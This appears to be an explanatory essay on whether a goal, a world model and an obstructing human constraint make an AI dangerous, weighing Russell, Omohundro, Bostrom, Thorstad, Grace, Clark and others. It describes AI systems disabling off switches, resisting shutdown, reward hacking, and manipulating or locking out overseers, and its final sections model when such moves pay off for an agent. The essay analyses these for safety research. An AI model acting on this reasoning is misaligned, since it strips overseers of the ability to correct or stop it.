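# Whether a goal, a world model and an obstructing human constraint are enough to make an AI system dangerous

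## What the claim says and what its terms mean

One claim in AI safety is that a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. On this view, it is enough that the machine pursues a goal, understands its surroundings well enough to plan, and works out that a human constraint prevents it from reaching that goal. Philosophers and computer scientists debated this claim well before anyone had a system to test it on.

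The standard illustration is a robot that fetches coffee, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). The robot's only instruction is to bring back coffee. Its owner may switch it off on the way, perhaps because she has changed her mind or because the robot is about to walk into a child, and then no coffee arrives. Russell argued that the robot therefore has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. The incentive follows from the errand, without anyone having built in a wish to survive.

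The robot is *goal-directed* if it chooses its actions because it expects them to bring about a certain outcome, here coffee on the table. This implies neither feeling nor consciousness. The Cold Takes blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculated where each move might lead and favoured the moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate. Its choices aimed at checkmate, though it did not desire checkmate as a person desires food. Not every AI system has to work this way. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports Eric Drexler's view that even a very advanced AI need not be an agent that plans towards a goal. It also reports the worry that people will find goal-directed systems too useful not to build.

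A *world model* is a system's internal representation of its surroundings, good enough to predict what its actions will lead to. The coffee robot's world model must include not only the route to the café but also the switch, the owner, and the fact that she can end the errand by pressing the switch. A robot without that knowledge has the same goal but leaves the switch alone, because the switch plays no part in its planning. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes a similar point about agents in general: two of them can share a goal but differ greatly in risk, because only one is good at modelling the people who control it. A system could also, at least in theory, have a world model without a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would use its world model to answer questions but pursue no goal in the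 world.

A *constraint* is anything people impose that limits what a system may or can do. Examples include the off switch, a rule against entering the study, a lock on the study door, and an owner who watches from the window. The robot can break a rule at any time, but it can't get past a lock until it finds a key. This difference matters a lot when interpreting an experiment.

The last piece is the *instrumental inference*, the conclusion that some step, such as getting round a constraint, would help achieve the goal. Russell set it out as a syllogism in the slides for one of his lectures. The robot must fetch the coffee, it cannot do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch. This conclusion is too strong, because the premises show only that disabling the switch would *help*. Whether the robot does so depends on what else affects its choice.

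### Malice and indifference

A *hostile disposition* is a standing tendency to seek harm to people for its own sake. When an indifferent robot ranks its options, harm to the owner makes an option neither better nor worse. Either robot might knock the owner down on the way to the café, the hostile one to hurt her and the indifferent one to keep her from reaching the switch.

One way to tell them apart is to remove what the robot gains by acting against its owner. If she removes the off switch, the indifferent robot no longer has any reason to do anything to her, while the hostile robot still has whatever reason it had before. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, made a related point in an online argument with Russell and others, published as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that once the robot has delivered the coffee,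 its instinct for self-preservation disappears and you can turn it off. LeCun meant this as reassurance, but his description also fits danger without malice, because the robot is a threat only until it finishes the errand.

The people who developed the claim insisted on this distinction. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) headed a section of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismissed machines that resent their low status as science fiction, and thought it more plausible that AI systems would find other uses for the resources humans need to survive. Russell (2019), writing in the New York Times, also dismissed the Hollywood robot that becomes conscious and "decides to hate humans".

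A system can care about the person who imposed a constraint without respecting the constraint. A robot that gives great weight to its owner's welfare will not knock her down, but it might still quietly disconnect the switch, since that hurts nobody. Clark argues more generally that a correctly specified goal of human welfare rules out destroying people but not managing their power to intervene.

### Two questions that the claim runs together

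The *necessity question* is whether a system must be hostile to be dangerous. The *sufficiency question* is whether a goal, a world model and the instrumental inference are enough to make it dangerous. The coffee robot shows why answering "no" to the first question doesn't imply "yes" to the second, though it is easy to assume it does.

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a robot in a toy Markov decision process, which is a mathematical model of an agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some probability, however small, that a human will switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best policy for getting coffee includes pressing the button, which can be shown by calculation. He added that the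 robot has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct. If that robot counts as dangerous, and it surely does, then this one case is enough to show that hostility is not necessary for an AI system to be dangerous.

A second robot has the same errand, the same knowledge of the switch and the same owner. It also works out that disabling the switch would make coffee more likely. Unlike the first robot, it leaves the switch alone, because it gives more weight to not breaking a constraint than to getting any cup of coffee. The *competing weight* is how heavily a system counts breaking a constraint against an option, whatever the gain for the goal. All three conditions hold for the second robot, but it is neither hostile nor dangerous. So the answer to the necessity question can be "no" without the answer to the sufficiency question being "yes".

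Russell's own remedy is another example of a harmless robot. In Scientific American, he described a machine that seeks to satisfy human values but is unsure what they are. Its owner reaching for the off switch is a sign that the machine was about to do something she would not want, so it has a positive reason to keep the switch working.

The hypothetical robots show that the three conditions don't guarantee danger, but this is little comfort, because the conditions may still make danger likely in the systems that people actually build. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it accounts for most of the interest of the sufficiency question. The answer depends on whether those systems have a competing weight, how large it is, and whether it remains effective when much of the goal is at stake.

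The online debate made little progress, partly because its participants were answering different questions. It began with an article in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied that the dangerous behaviour needs no such drive, which is a claim about necessity. LeCun then said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build a coffee machine that did not know that coffee isn't worth a life. Those replies are about sufficiency, because the conclusion no longer follows if the objective also gives weight to something that competes with the goal. Russell and LeCun each told the other that he was "completely missing the point". The remaining disagreement was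 about engineering. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that designers could write every necessary caveat into an objective, and expected commercial pressure to put machines on the market before they were safe enough. LeCun thought that people would correct objectives as problems surfaced, much as they do with laws.

### Three levels of danger

"Dangerous" covers a wide range of outcomes. If the coffee robot secretly tapes over its switch and then returns with the coffee, it has taken an *unauthorised action*, because it has broken a constraint without permission, but no one is hurt. If it injures or kills the owner to keep her from the switch, it has done *serious harm*. A *catastrophe* is harm on a far larger scale. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, uses human extinction as its measure for the most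 severe risks, and Bengio and colleagues add an irreversible loss of human control over AI agents.

Each level requires more than the one below it. A robot needs hands and a moment alone to tape over a switch. It can hurt its owner only if it is also in a position where hurting her serves the errand, and if her injury counts for little in its choice. A catastrophe requires powers that no kitchen robot has, and the failure of everyone who would try to stop it. Several objections in the debate concern what a catastrophe requires. Zador observed that killing people is risky for a robot that is not omnipotent, because people retaliate. LeCun noted that physics limits even the cleverest machine and leaves it open to attack. These are decent reasons to doubt a catastrophe, but they have almost no bearing on the taped-over switch. Zador also suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a force field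 around its switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things to avoid.

For the same reason, evidence of unauthorised actions is not evidence of catastrophe. If a system disables a switch in a test, that shows it will break a constraint under those conditions, but not that it would injure someone to do so, let alone that it could defeat organised resistance. Bengio and colleagues argue for precaution because a catastrophe would be extremely severe and its likelihood is very hard to estimate. Their argument supports taking care when there is no good estimate, and accepting it does not require treating small incidents as one.

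### Where the claim comes from

The worry predates the coffee robot example. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Russell quotes in Scientific American, warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire. Wiener was describing a machine that people already could not interfere with, and the later claim adds that a machine might itself prevent people from interfering.

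Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave that addition its first well-known form, using the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that such a robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, all "because of the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". He meant this to hold however the system was built. But he said the robot would do these things "without special precautions", and he described a "drive" as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The original claim therefore allowed that something could stop the behaviour, a condition people often drop when they retell the argument. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, also omits it and argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means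 playing none, you should try to stay on.

Omohundro was pessimistic about some ways of counteracting a drive. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he imagined engineers who want to stop a system from rewriting its own code. If they put up barriers, the system will treat them as "problems to solve". If they give it a kind of revulsion at changing itself, it may build a separate program to do the forbidden work for it. In this report's terms, a competing weight on one narrow act can leave a closely related act unpenalised.

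The most quoted line comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of AI safety. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Unlike the coffee robot's owner, who is an obstacle, the people in this example are raw material, and the AI already has technology that can rearrange matter on the scale of the solar system. The remark is therefore about catastrophe from the start and assumes that the AI has the power to cause it. In an exchange reported by Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky told the economist Bryan Caplan that an AI needn't specifically hate you to hurt you. Caplan disputed other parts of the case but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

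The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these arguments into two theses. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of such intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about the decimals of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad questions this inference in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Bostrom's first example of such an aim is self-preservation, since even an agent that places no value on its own survival would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have reason to stay in existence to achieve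 its goal.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He remarked that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. He also warned that such reasons do not make an agent's particular actions easy to predict.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) introduced general readers to the coffee robot. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, retells the example as one in which the goal of serving coffee contains an implicit subgoal of staying switched on, and a sufficiently intelligent machine can figure out how to disable its off switch.

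### From imagined robots to language models

All of these texts describe imagined machines. Researchers can now test the claim mostly on *language-model agents*. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. It becomes an agent when it uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and acts over many steps to complete a task. Cold Takes gives the example of an assistant whose user asks it to buy a great television at a great price. Its options include misleading a seller and exploiting a security flaw, and it could do either without malice if that helped its plan.

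Developers often train such systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that behavior that scored well becomes more likely. Unlike Russell with his toy robot, developers don't write the goal into the system directly, and the system may end up pursuing something other than what the score was supposed to measure.

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot whose objective is to maximize its internal count of victories. The robot can increase the count directly, without playing chess. Reward hacking does not always break a constraint, but it can, for example if the robot has been ordered not to touch the file that stores the count.

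A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes as it reasons, before or between its actions. Researchers search it for signs of the instrumental inference, such as a sentence about a rule that blocks the task and a way around that rule. But a chain of thought is itself part of the model's output, and it may leave out considerations that affected what the model did.

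## The philosophical argument and its missing premise

The coffee robot makes the argument look shorter than it is. Written out in full, it has seven steps:

1. The system has a goal.
2. It has a world model.
3. People have imposed a constraint that makes success less likely.
4. The system concludes that getting round the constraint would help.
5. It acts against the constraint.
6. That action does serious harm.
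7. The harm grows into a catastrophe.

The three conditions and the constraint are only enough to reach step 4 of the argument, and none of this is yet an action.

Even the conclusion in step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps alone. Clark, who thinks the danger comes from goal-directedness rather than malice, adds that the agent must treat its goal as "settled" and see no corrective value in an override. Certainty about the goal is not enough. A robot may know exactly which coffee to fetch but still be clumsy, in which case it is more likely to succeed if its owner can stop it before it walks into a glass door. The robot must also be able to do something about the switch without unacceptable drawbacks. If it can't, Clark says, it has a regret but no incentive to act.

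The larger gap is between steps 4 and 5. An agent can recognise a threat to its goal without doing anything about it. Clark writes that an agent's own reasoning will ensure that such threats are "recognized and handled", but the instrumental inference accounts only for the recognition. Clark concedes this elsewhere, calling the argument's conclusion "an incentive, not a prediction".

Some invented numbers make the gap easier to see. Suppose the robot gets the coffee 95 times in 100 if it leaves its switch alone, and 99 times in 100 if it disables it. If a cup of coffee is worth 100 points, disabling the switch gains 4 points on average. The instrumental inference is the observation that 4 is greater than zero. What the robot does depends on whether 4 is greater than its competing weight, the number of points an option loses for breaking a constraint. In general, the robot breaks the constraint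 only if

(chance of success if it breaks the constraint − chance if it keeps it) × value of success > competing weight.

The missing premise is that the gain from disabling the switch exceeds the weight the robot places on leaving it alone. If that weight is zero, any gain is enough. A weight of 10 is more than the gain here, so the robot leaves the switch alone even though its world model correctly predicts that disabling it would help.

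### Money, banks and world domination

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and adds a much stronger one, on which he thinks the case for catastrophe rests. Applied to power, they are:

- *Goal Realization*: power would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
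- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and although he might sometimes compromise these values, he would not abandon them even for a great gain. Most people pursue money to some degree, far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks people don't seek such control partly because most of them find it unappealing, and not just because they expect to fail.

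The condition "if he could get away with it" removes the fear of prison, so only the weight Thorstad gives to other things keeps him from robbing the bank. The example therefore shows that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization. It doesn't show that a machine will have scruples, since Thorstad got his from being human and a machine has only what its designers and training gave it. His point is that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a very strong claim, so its proponents need a strong argument for it.

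One candidate for the missing premise is that people will build *misaligned* systems, meaning systems with goals that people did not intend or would not want. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea is misaligned but no cause for concern. The argument needs far worse misalignment, and he describes two possible forms. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent counts human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, the agent values some goal so highly that enough progress on it outweighs disempowerment.

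In the inequality above, underweighting makes the right-hand side too small, and swamping makes the left-hand side too large. A weight of 10 stops the robot from breaking a rule for a 4-point gain, but it would prevent almost no violations if the same robot were working on a cure for cancer worth a million points. A system could therefore behave well on small errands and badly when its goal matters more, even if the weight it gives to rules stays the same.

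Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. He cites an agent whose score depended on the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys, but started collecting keys and ignoring chests. He points out that these systems were very simple and that their mistakes fell far short of what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. He seems right about catastrophe, but his point is less reassuring about small violations, because the tomato agent gave no weight to what its designers cared about.

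Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the convergence claim against an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He models ignorance about an agent's goals by treating them as randomly assigned, and assumes that the agent always chooses the option that best serves those goals in expectation. He concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict rather little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the kind of system that could cause a catastrophe.

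Developers do not assign goals at random. Tarsney recognises this and says the case for catastrophe also needs a premise about how hard it is to confidently train bad tendencies out of an agent before deployment. He is unsure how hard that will be.

### What a chatbot's answer is worth

Part of Thorstad's evidence that modern systems have something like scruples is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he called "far from the best". He based it on Russell's example of a superintelligent machine that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the same sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it said no, because its goal would be to end suffering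 and save lives, not to create unnecessary harm.

This does count against the old worry, illustrated by Russell's story, that a machine will follow its instructions too literally. The model interpreted "as quickly as possible" as excluding mass murder, though nobody had written that exclusion into its instructions. Thorstad concludes that designers may not need to spell out human values in full for an advanced system to respect them.

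The answer is much weaker evidence about what GPT-4o would do. It shows that the model can represent the moral objection, which is part of its world model. The coffee robot might also know that its owner would object to it disabling the switch. The important question is how much the objection counts when something is at stake. Nothing was at stake in Thorstad's conversation, because the model had no task to finish and lost nothing by refusing. Thorstad also named the atrocity outright in his question, whereas an agent halfway through a long job may encounter a constraint as an error message, with nobody there to ask it whether getting around the constraint would be wrong.

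Developers also train chat models to answer such questions acceptably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the resulting tendencies, which makes them look like "a shallow behavioral gloss". They also list cases in which language models appear to have tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves, although they caution that a chain of thought may not accurately reflect the model's computation. Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plans. If so, the answer he received could have come from either a scrupulous system or a deceptive one.

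The answer is still some evidence of how the model would act. A language-model agent acts by producing text, including the commands it runs, and the same training shapes its answers and its actions, so the two are probably connected. Thorstad offers no evidence of how close the connection is. Measuring that requires testing what models do when a rule gets in the way of a task, and a refusal to infect humanity would be weak evidence about smaller violations.

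### Which plan the system picks

Some people think the danger doesn't depend on the system's character. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would, with very high probability, kill everyone. On his view the danger comes from the task itself, not from a mind that hates humans, because most ways of pushing the world into such a hard-to-reach state are deadly.

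If he is right, building a machine that only recommends plans for people to carry out won't help much. Bensinger warns against thinking of a dangerous program as a lion that is safe as long as it stays in its cage. People can still cause the harm themselves by following a lethal plan they don't understand.

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on instrumental convergence and proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, objects that this argument swaps one claim for another. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*, while Bensinger's claim, which Turner calls *success-conditioned convergence*, is about most *plans* for achieving one very hard goal. You can't predict what a system will do from either claim without also assuming something about how it generates and chooses plans.

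Turner compares the situation to standing in a long hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. You have only a few minutes, so you can't have both, whatever you are like, but which fruit you get, if any, depends on you. Similarly, the world determines how much success a system must give up to stay safe, which Turner calls the *alignment tax*, but whether the system accepts this loss depends on the system. If a system that cares only about success would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and one that discards every unsafe plan would succeed 60 per cent of the time, the tax is 30 percentage points.

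Each side is right in one extreme case. If a task has no safe solution, any system that attempts it is dangerous, and the danger is in the task. The danger comes entirely from the way the system chooses if safe plans are easy to find. Bensinger's random draw is itself a way of choosing, so it is not neutral between these cases. It keeps any plan that succeeds, whether or not anyone survives, which amounts to giving survival a competing weight of zero.

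A commenter objected to Bensinger that many short plans for a very hard task would consist of running another powerful AI and following its instructions. The commenter thought this made the argument mostly circular, and doubted that such a strange collection of plans is a good guide to real systems. Bensinger replied that this just adds a step to the explanation of how the plan kills people. His reply answers the charge of circularity but not the doubt about real systems. A language model learns from what people have written, so there is no obvious reason for its plans to resemble a random draw from all the plans that would work.

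The forum essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tries to reach Bensinger's conclusion from a more familiar starting point. It imagines a very capable text predictor with no wants and no memory. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The essay then supposes that someone runs this program, and that copies of the model detect and fix their poor coordination, spread across the local computers and become a self-improving swarm.

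If this could happen, a system could be dangerous without hostility or even a goal, because the original model had no goal. It wrote the program because the program was a good answer. But answers here are judged only by how likely they are to produce paperclips, so the story also depends on harm being given no weight. It depends, too, on someone or something running the program. In the version that ends well, the user reads the code and decides not to run it. A language-model agent that runs its own commands would remove that protection.

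Turner allows for a weaker claim that could rescue much of Bensinger's argument. Perhaps training a system hard for success produces, by default, a system that selects dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are unsafe. If nine out of ten successful attempts at a task break some constraint, and the score records only success, then most of the attempts that training reinforces break a constraint. Any weight the system initially gave to competing considerations would tend to shrink. Developers could counter this by lowering the score for violations they can detect. This claim can be tested, and it gives the best reason to expect trouble from systems optimised for very hard tasks, but it depends on the effects of training and doesn't follow from the nature of plans alone.

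### Systems that only loosely pursue a goal

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions the first step of the argument. She thinks "goal-directed" is vague enough to cover very different things. One extreme is a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever scores highest on a single fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Such a system has a reason to control anything that might affect its score. But no real system can do enough computation to maximise exactly, and Grace suspects that many useful ones will fall far short of doing so.

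She describes a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy houses or tending to pursue tidiness more consistently over time. She also imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they don't invent technology for manipulating everybody's brains, because that isn't something such a person does.

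She thinks economic pressure need not push AI systems all the way to maximisation. Employers often prefer a worker who predictably follows the rules to one who advances the company in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI systems may feel the same. Many goals are also short-term. A player who cares about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend the time acquiring resources for better chess later.

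Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the best reply, arguing that a system can fall well short of maximising and still respond to instrumental incentives. Planning is a flexible way to solve problems, so very capable systems will probably plan, even if their training seems only to link good actions to familiar situations. A system that can plan can notice that power is useful. Even a system that ran purely on learned habits might have habits of gaining power, because its habits would have survived training by being useful. Similarly, no person is a perfect maximiser, but plausibly many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely.

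They concede that systems of this kind may be less drawn to extremes. The same goes for systems with closed-ended goals. "Have fun tonight" gives an agent far less reason to gather resources than "maximise pleasure", which has no limit in time or space. Grace's objection is therefore strongest as a reason to doubt that AI systems would cause a catastrophe, and gives little reason to doubt that they would commit smaller violations. An AI system that behaves like a Walmart manager probably won't try to take over the world, but managers do sometimes get round rules that keep them from meeting a target.

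### Is indifference a disposition?

The argument may not need another premise. A defender could say that indifference to rules is only the absence of a scruple, so a system that gives rules no weight is fully described by its goal, its world model and its inference.

This reply works if "has a goal" means having only one objective. Clark quotes the field's standard textbook on a chess machine that blackmails its opponent and hijacks extra computing power, behaviour the textbook calls "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective". A machine with a sole objective ranks every option by that objective, so its competing weight is zero by definition. For that machine, the three conditions are enough to produce a violation, as long as it has the opportunity and the violation would help the goal more than hurt it.

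Few of today's systems obviously fit that description. A language-model agent has a task, but it also has whatever habits of caution and refusal its developers trained into it. It has a goal only in the ordinary sense, which leaves open what else affects its choices. The argument seems stronger than it is when someone cites systems with goals in the ordinary sense to support a conclusion that holds only for systems with a sole objective.

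Giving constraints no weight also fits the usual idea of a disposition, a standing tendency that appears under the right conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A robot that gives constraints no weight may go for years without breaking one, because none has got in the way of fetching the coffee, and then break the first one that does. The robot that leaves its switch alone differs from this one only in giving weight to something that competes with its goal.

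The same point holds for people in Thorstad's bank example. A man who sees that he could get away with the robbery, and who cares about neither the law nor the cashier's terror, might rob the bank without hating the cashier. He would ignore the cashier if the vault were empty. Still, anyone explaining why he robbed the bank and Thorstad did not would have to mention his character, because his indifference is part of it.

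If "goal" has its ordinary meaning, a goal, a world model and an obstructing human constraint are not enough to make an AI system dangerous. The system must also give the constraint too little weight. It can do that without wanting to hurt anyone, so a system does not need to be malicious to be dangerous.

A critic might reply that almost every goal-directed system will have this indifference unless somebody works hard to prevent it. That is plausible for an objective that someone writes by hand, since any consideration the author forgets has a weight of zero. Grace doubts that it is true of systems that learn from examples. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single element, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the resulting future. Grace answers that you could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet programs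 that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A system that learns values from plenty of examples might likewise get them roughly right.

Grace allows one large exception, which is that a system might understand its situation well enough to pretend to have the values its developers want. Values that are only roughly right may also not be good enough when the stakes are high, as Thorstad's rapid swamping shows. But her argument makes total indifference a poor default assumption about systems that learn from people.

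Incomplete preferences could also fill the gap, as competing weight could. Clark points out that the argument assumes an agent that can rank any two outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building an agent whose preferences are incomplete, so that it does not rank some outcomes against each other. Clark accepts that such an agent "falls outside the argument entirely".

### From a broken constraint to a catastrophe

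A system that breaks a constraint has only reached step 5. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is a failure-mode analysis that traces possible routes to disaster and examines which other barriers would have to fail along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that an AI system need not be malevolent to be dangerous, but they insist that having an incentive in an idealised model is not the same as acting on it, let alone succeeding.

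Their typical route starts with a hazardous process involving AI. The process has serious effects in the real world, and those effects spread. People then fail to stop them, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and the survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what matters. Each transition needs its own evidence.

For a system acting on its own, the paper considers capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, how long the system's activity persists, its ability to anticipate and adapt to opposition, and how weak the surrounding safeguards are. The paper does not require all of these factors to be present, since one brief action through a powerful interface could do lasting damage. Access alone can make an enormous difference. A planner that gives constraints no weight can do limited harm in a kitchen but could do a great deal if connected to an electricity grid.

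Harm spreads because essential services depend on each other. Electricity supports communications, communications support transport and emergency services, and a failure in one can delay repairs to another. Spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can stop the spread at any point, unless they depend on whatever failed. Mathematical models of connected networks show that failures can cascade, but not that a real cascade would end civilisation.

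The paper distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Extinction is especially hard to argue for, because people live all over the world and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Even a process that wrecked every global institution would need some other way to kill all the survivors. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they may live comfortably but have no meaningful influence over the future and no realistic way of regaining it.

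Sienicki and Sienicki express the probability of a permanent outcome as the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the probability that such a catastrophe leads to a permanent outcome. The second is the probability of reaching a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe. They don't estimate any of these probabilities, so their framework shows what an argument for extinction would have to establish, but not how likely extinction is.

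The last term in the equation matters because disempowerment could happen gradually. People might hand over one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until they could no longer take them back. Clark's agent, which protects people's welfare but manages their power to intervene, could leave people in a similar position. But Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Adam Bales suggesting that several kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of catastrophe.

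Gradual dependence can also make an off switch less useful. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a machine off is often a practical and effective safeguard. But it stops only one component, while the dangerous process may run through several systems or through people who have already acted on the machine's output. An organisation may also have the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down but hesitate because it has no other way to run a hospital or a payment network. The switch then goes unused even though the machine has done nothing to prevent its use.

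## Mathematical models of an agent that can be switched off

A mathematical model of the coffee robot needs a symbol for every assumption, including those a story could easily omit. Let a delivered coffee have value 1 and a failed errand value 0. If the robot leaves its switch alone, its owner stops it with probability q. Disabling the switch reduces expected success by c, because doing so takes time and might damage something. Let w be the competing weight against disabling it.

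Assume that nothing else can go wrong. The robot then expects 1 − q if it leaves the switch alone, while disabling the switch scores 1 − c − w. It disables the switch when the second number is larger, which simplifies to

q − c > w.

In the previous section's inequality, suppose success is worth 1, c is 0.05 and w is zero. If the owner would stop the robot one time in five (q = 0.2), disabling the switch gains q − c = 0.15. Nothing counts against that gain, so the robot disables the switch. An otherwise identical robot with w = 0.3 leaves the switch alone, because the gain is smaller than w. If q rises to 0.6, the gain rises to 0.55, and the second robot disables its switch too.

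The formula has no term for hostility. Adding one, so that a robot valued its owner's injury for its own sake, would make a violation more likely, but the first robot disables its switch without one. The two robots make opposite choices at q = 0.2 only because w differs.

A fixed weight does not always protect the switch. The second robot's choice flips at q = 0.35, so a stricter owner, who intervenes more often, gives it more reason to disable the switch. A weight of 0.95 would be enough at any q, since q cannot exceed 1, but only while a coffee is worth no more than 1. The owner can also make the switch harder to disable. If she puts it in a steel box, so that disabling it lowers the robot's utility by 0.25, even the robot with no competing weight leaves it alone at q = 0.2, because it never concludes that disabling the switch would help.

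### Supervision as a cost

Clark generalizes this model. If people intervene with probability v, and an intervention reduces achievement of the goal by L on average, then the expected loss from supervision is d = vL. For the coffee robot, v is q and L is a whole coffee. If the owner usually only delays the robot, L might be half a coffee, which would halve d.

Clark argues that d is positive for a very wide class of goals, but his conclusion depends mostly on his conditions. The goal must take time and require the agent to keep running, and it must not itself be human welfare. The agent must also treat the goal as settled and expect nothing useful from an override. Clark admits that with these conditions the claim is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition.

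What the agent does about the cost is a separate calculation. It can put up with supervision, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they intervene less, or take away their power to intervene. Clark scores each of the last three as

(chance of success × part of d recovered) − cost of trying − (chance of provoking people × extra loss if provoked).

Putting up with supervision scores zero, so another response has to score above zero to be worth trying.

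Getting rid of people has a further drawback for the agent, because people supply electricity, hardware and repairs. Suppose supervision lowers the agent's score on its goal by 0.2 and losing those supplies would lower it by 0.3. Removing people would then leave the agent 0.1 worse off, even if the attempt took no resources and was certain to succeed. But the agent would lose very little by locking out only the few people who hold the switch, and a more capable agent needs less from everyone else. Clark's model also compares options in a single round, so it can't represent an agent that first makes itself self-sufficient and acts later. He points out that employees and firms face a similar calculation. They almost never remove their bosses or regulators, but they often lobby them and make themselves hard to replace.

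Clark estimates how strongly caring about people would deter an agent from manipulating its overseers. He roughly guesses that 20,000 people work at AI laboratories and regulators, or about 2.5 per million of the world's 8.1 billion people. If the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, manipulating the overseers reduces that sum by at most their whole welfare, or about 2.5 millionths of the total. Any manipulation that adds more than that to the total is still worthwhile by the agent's goal.

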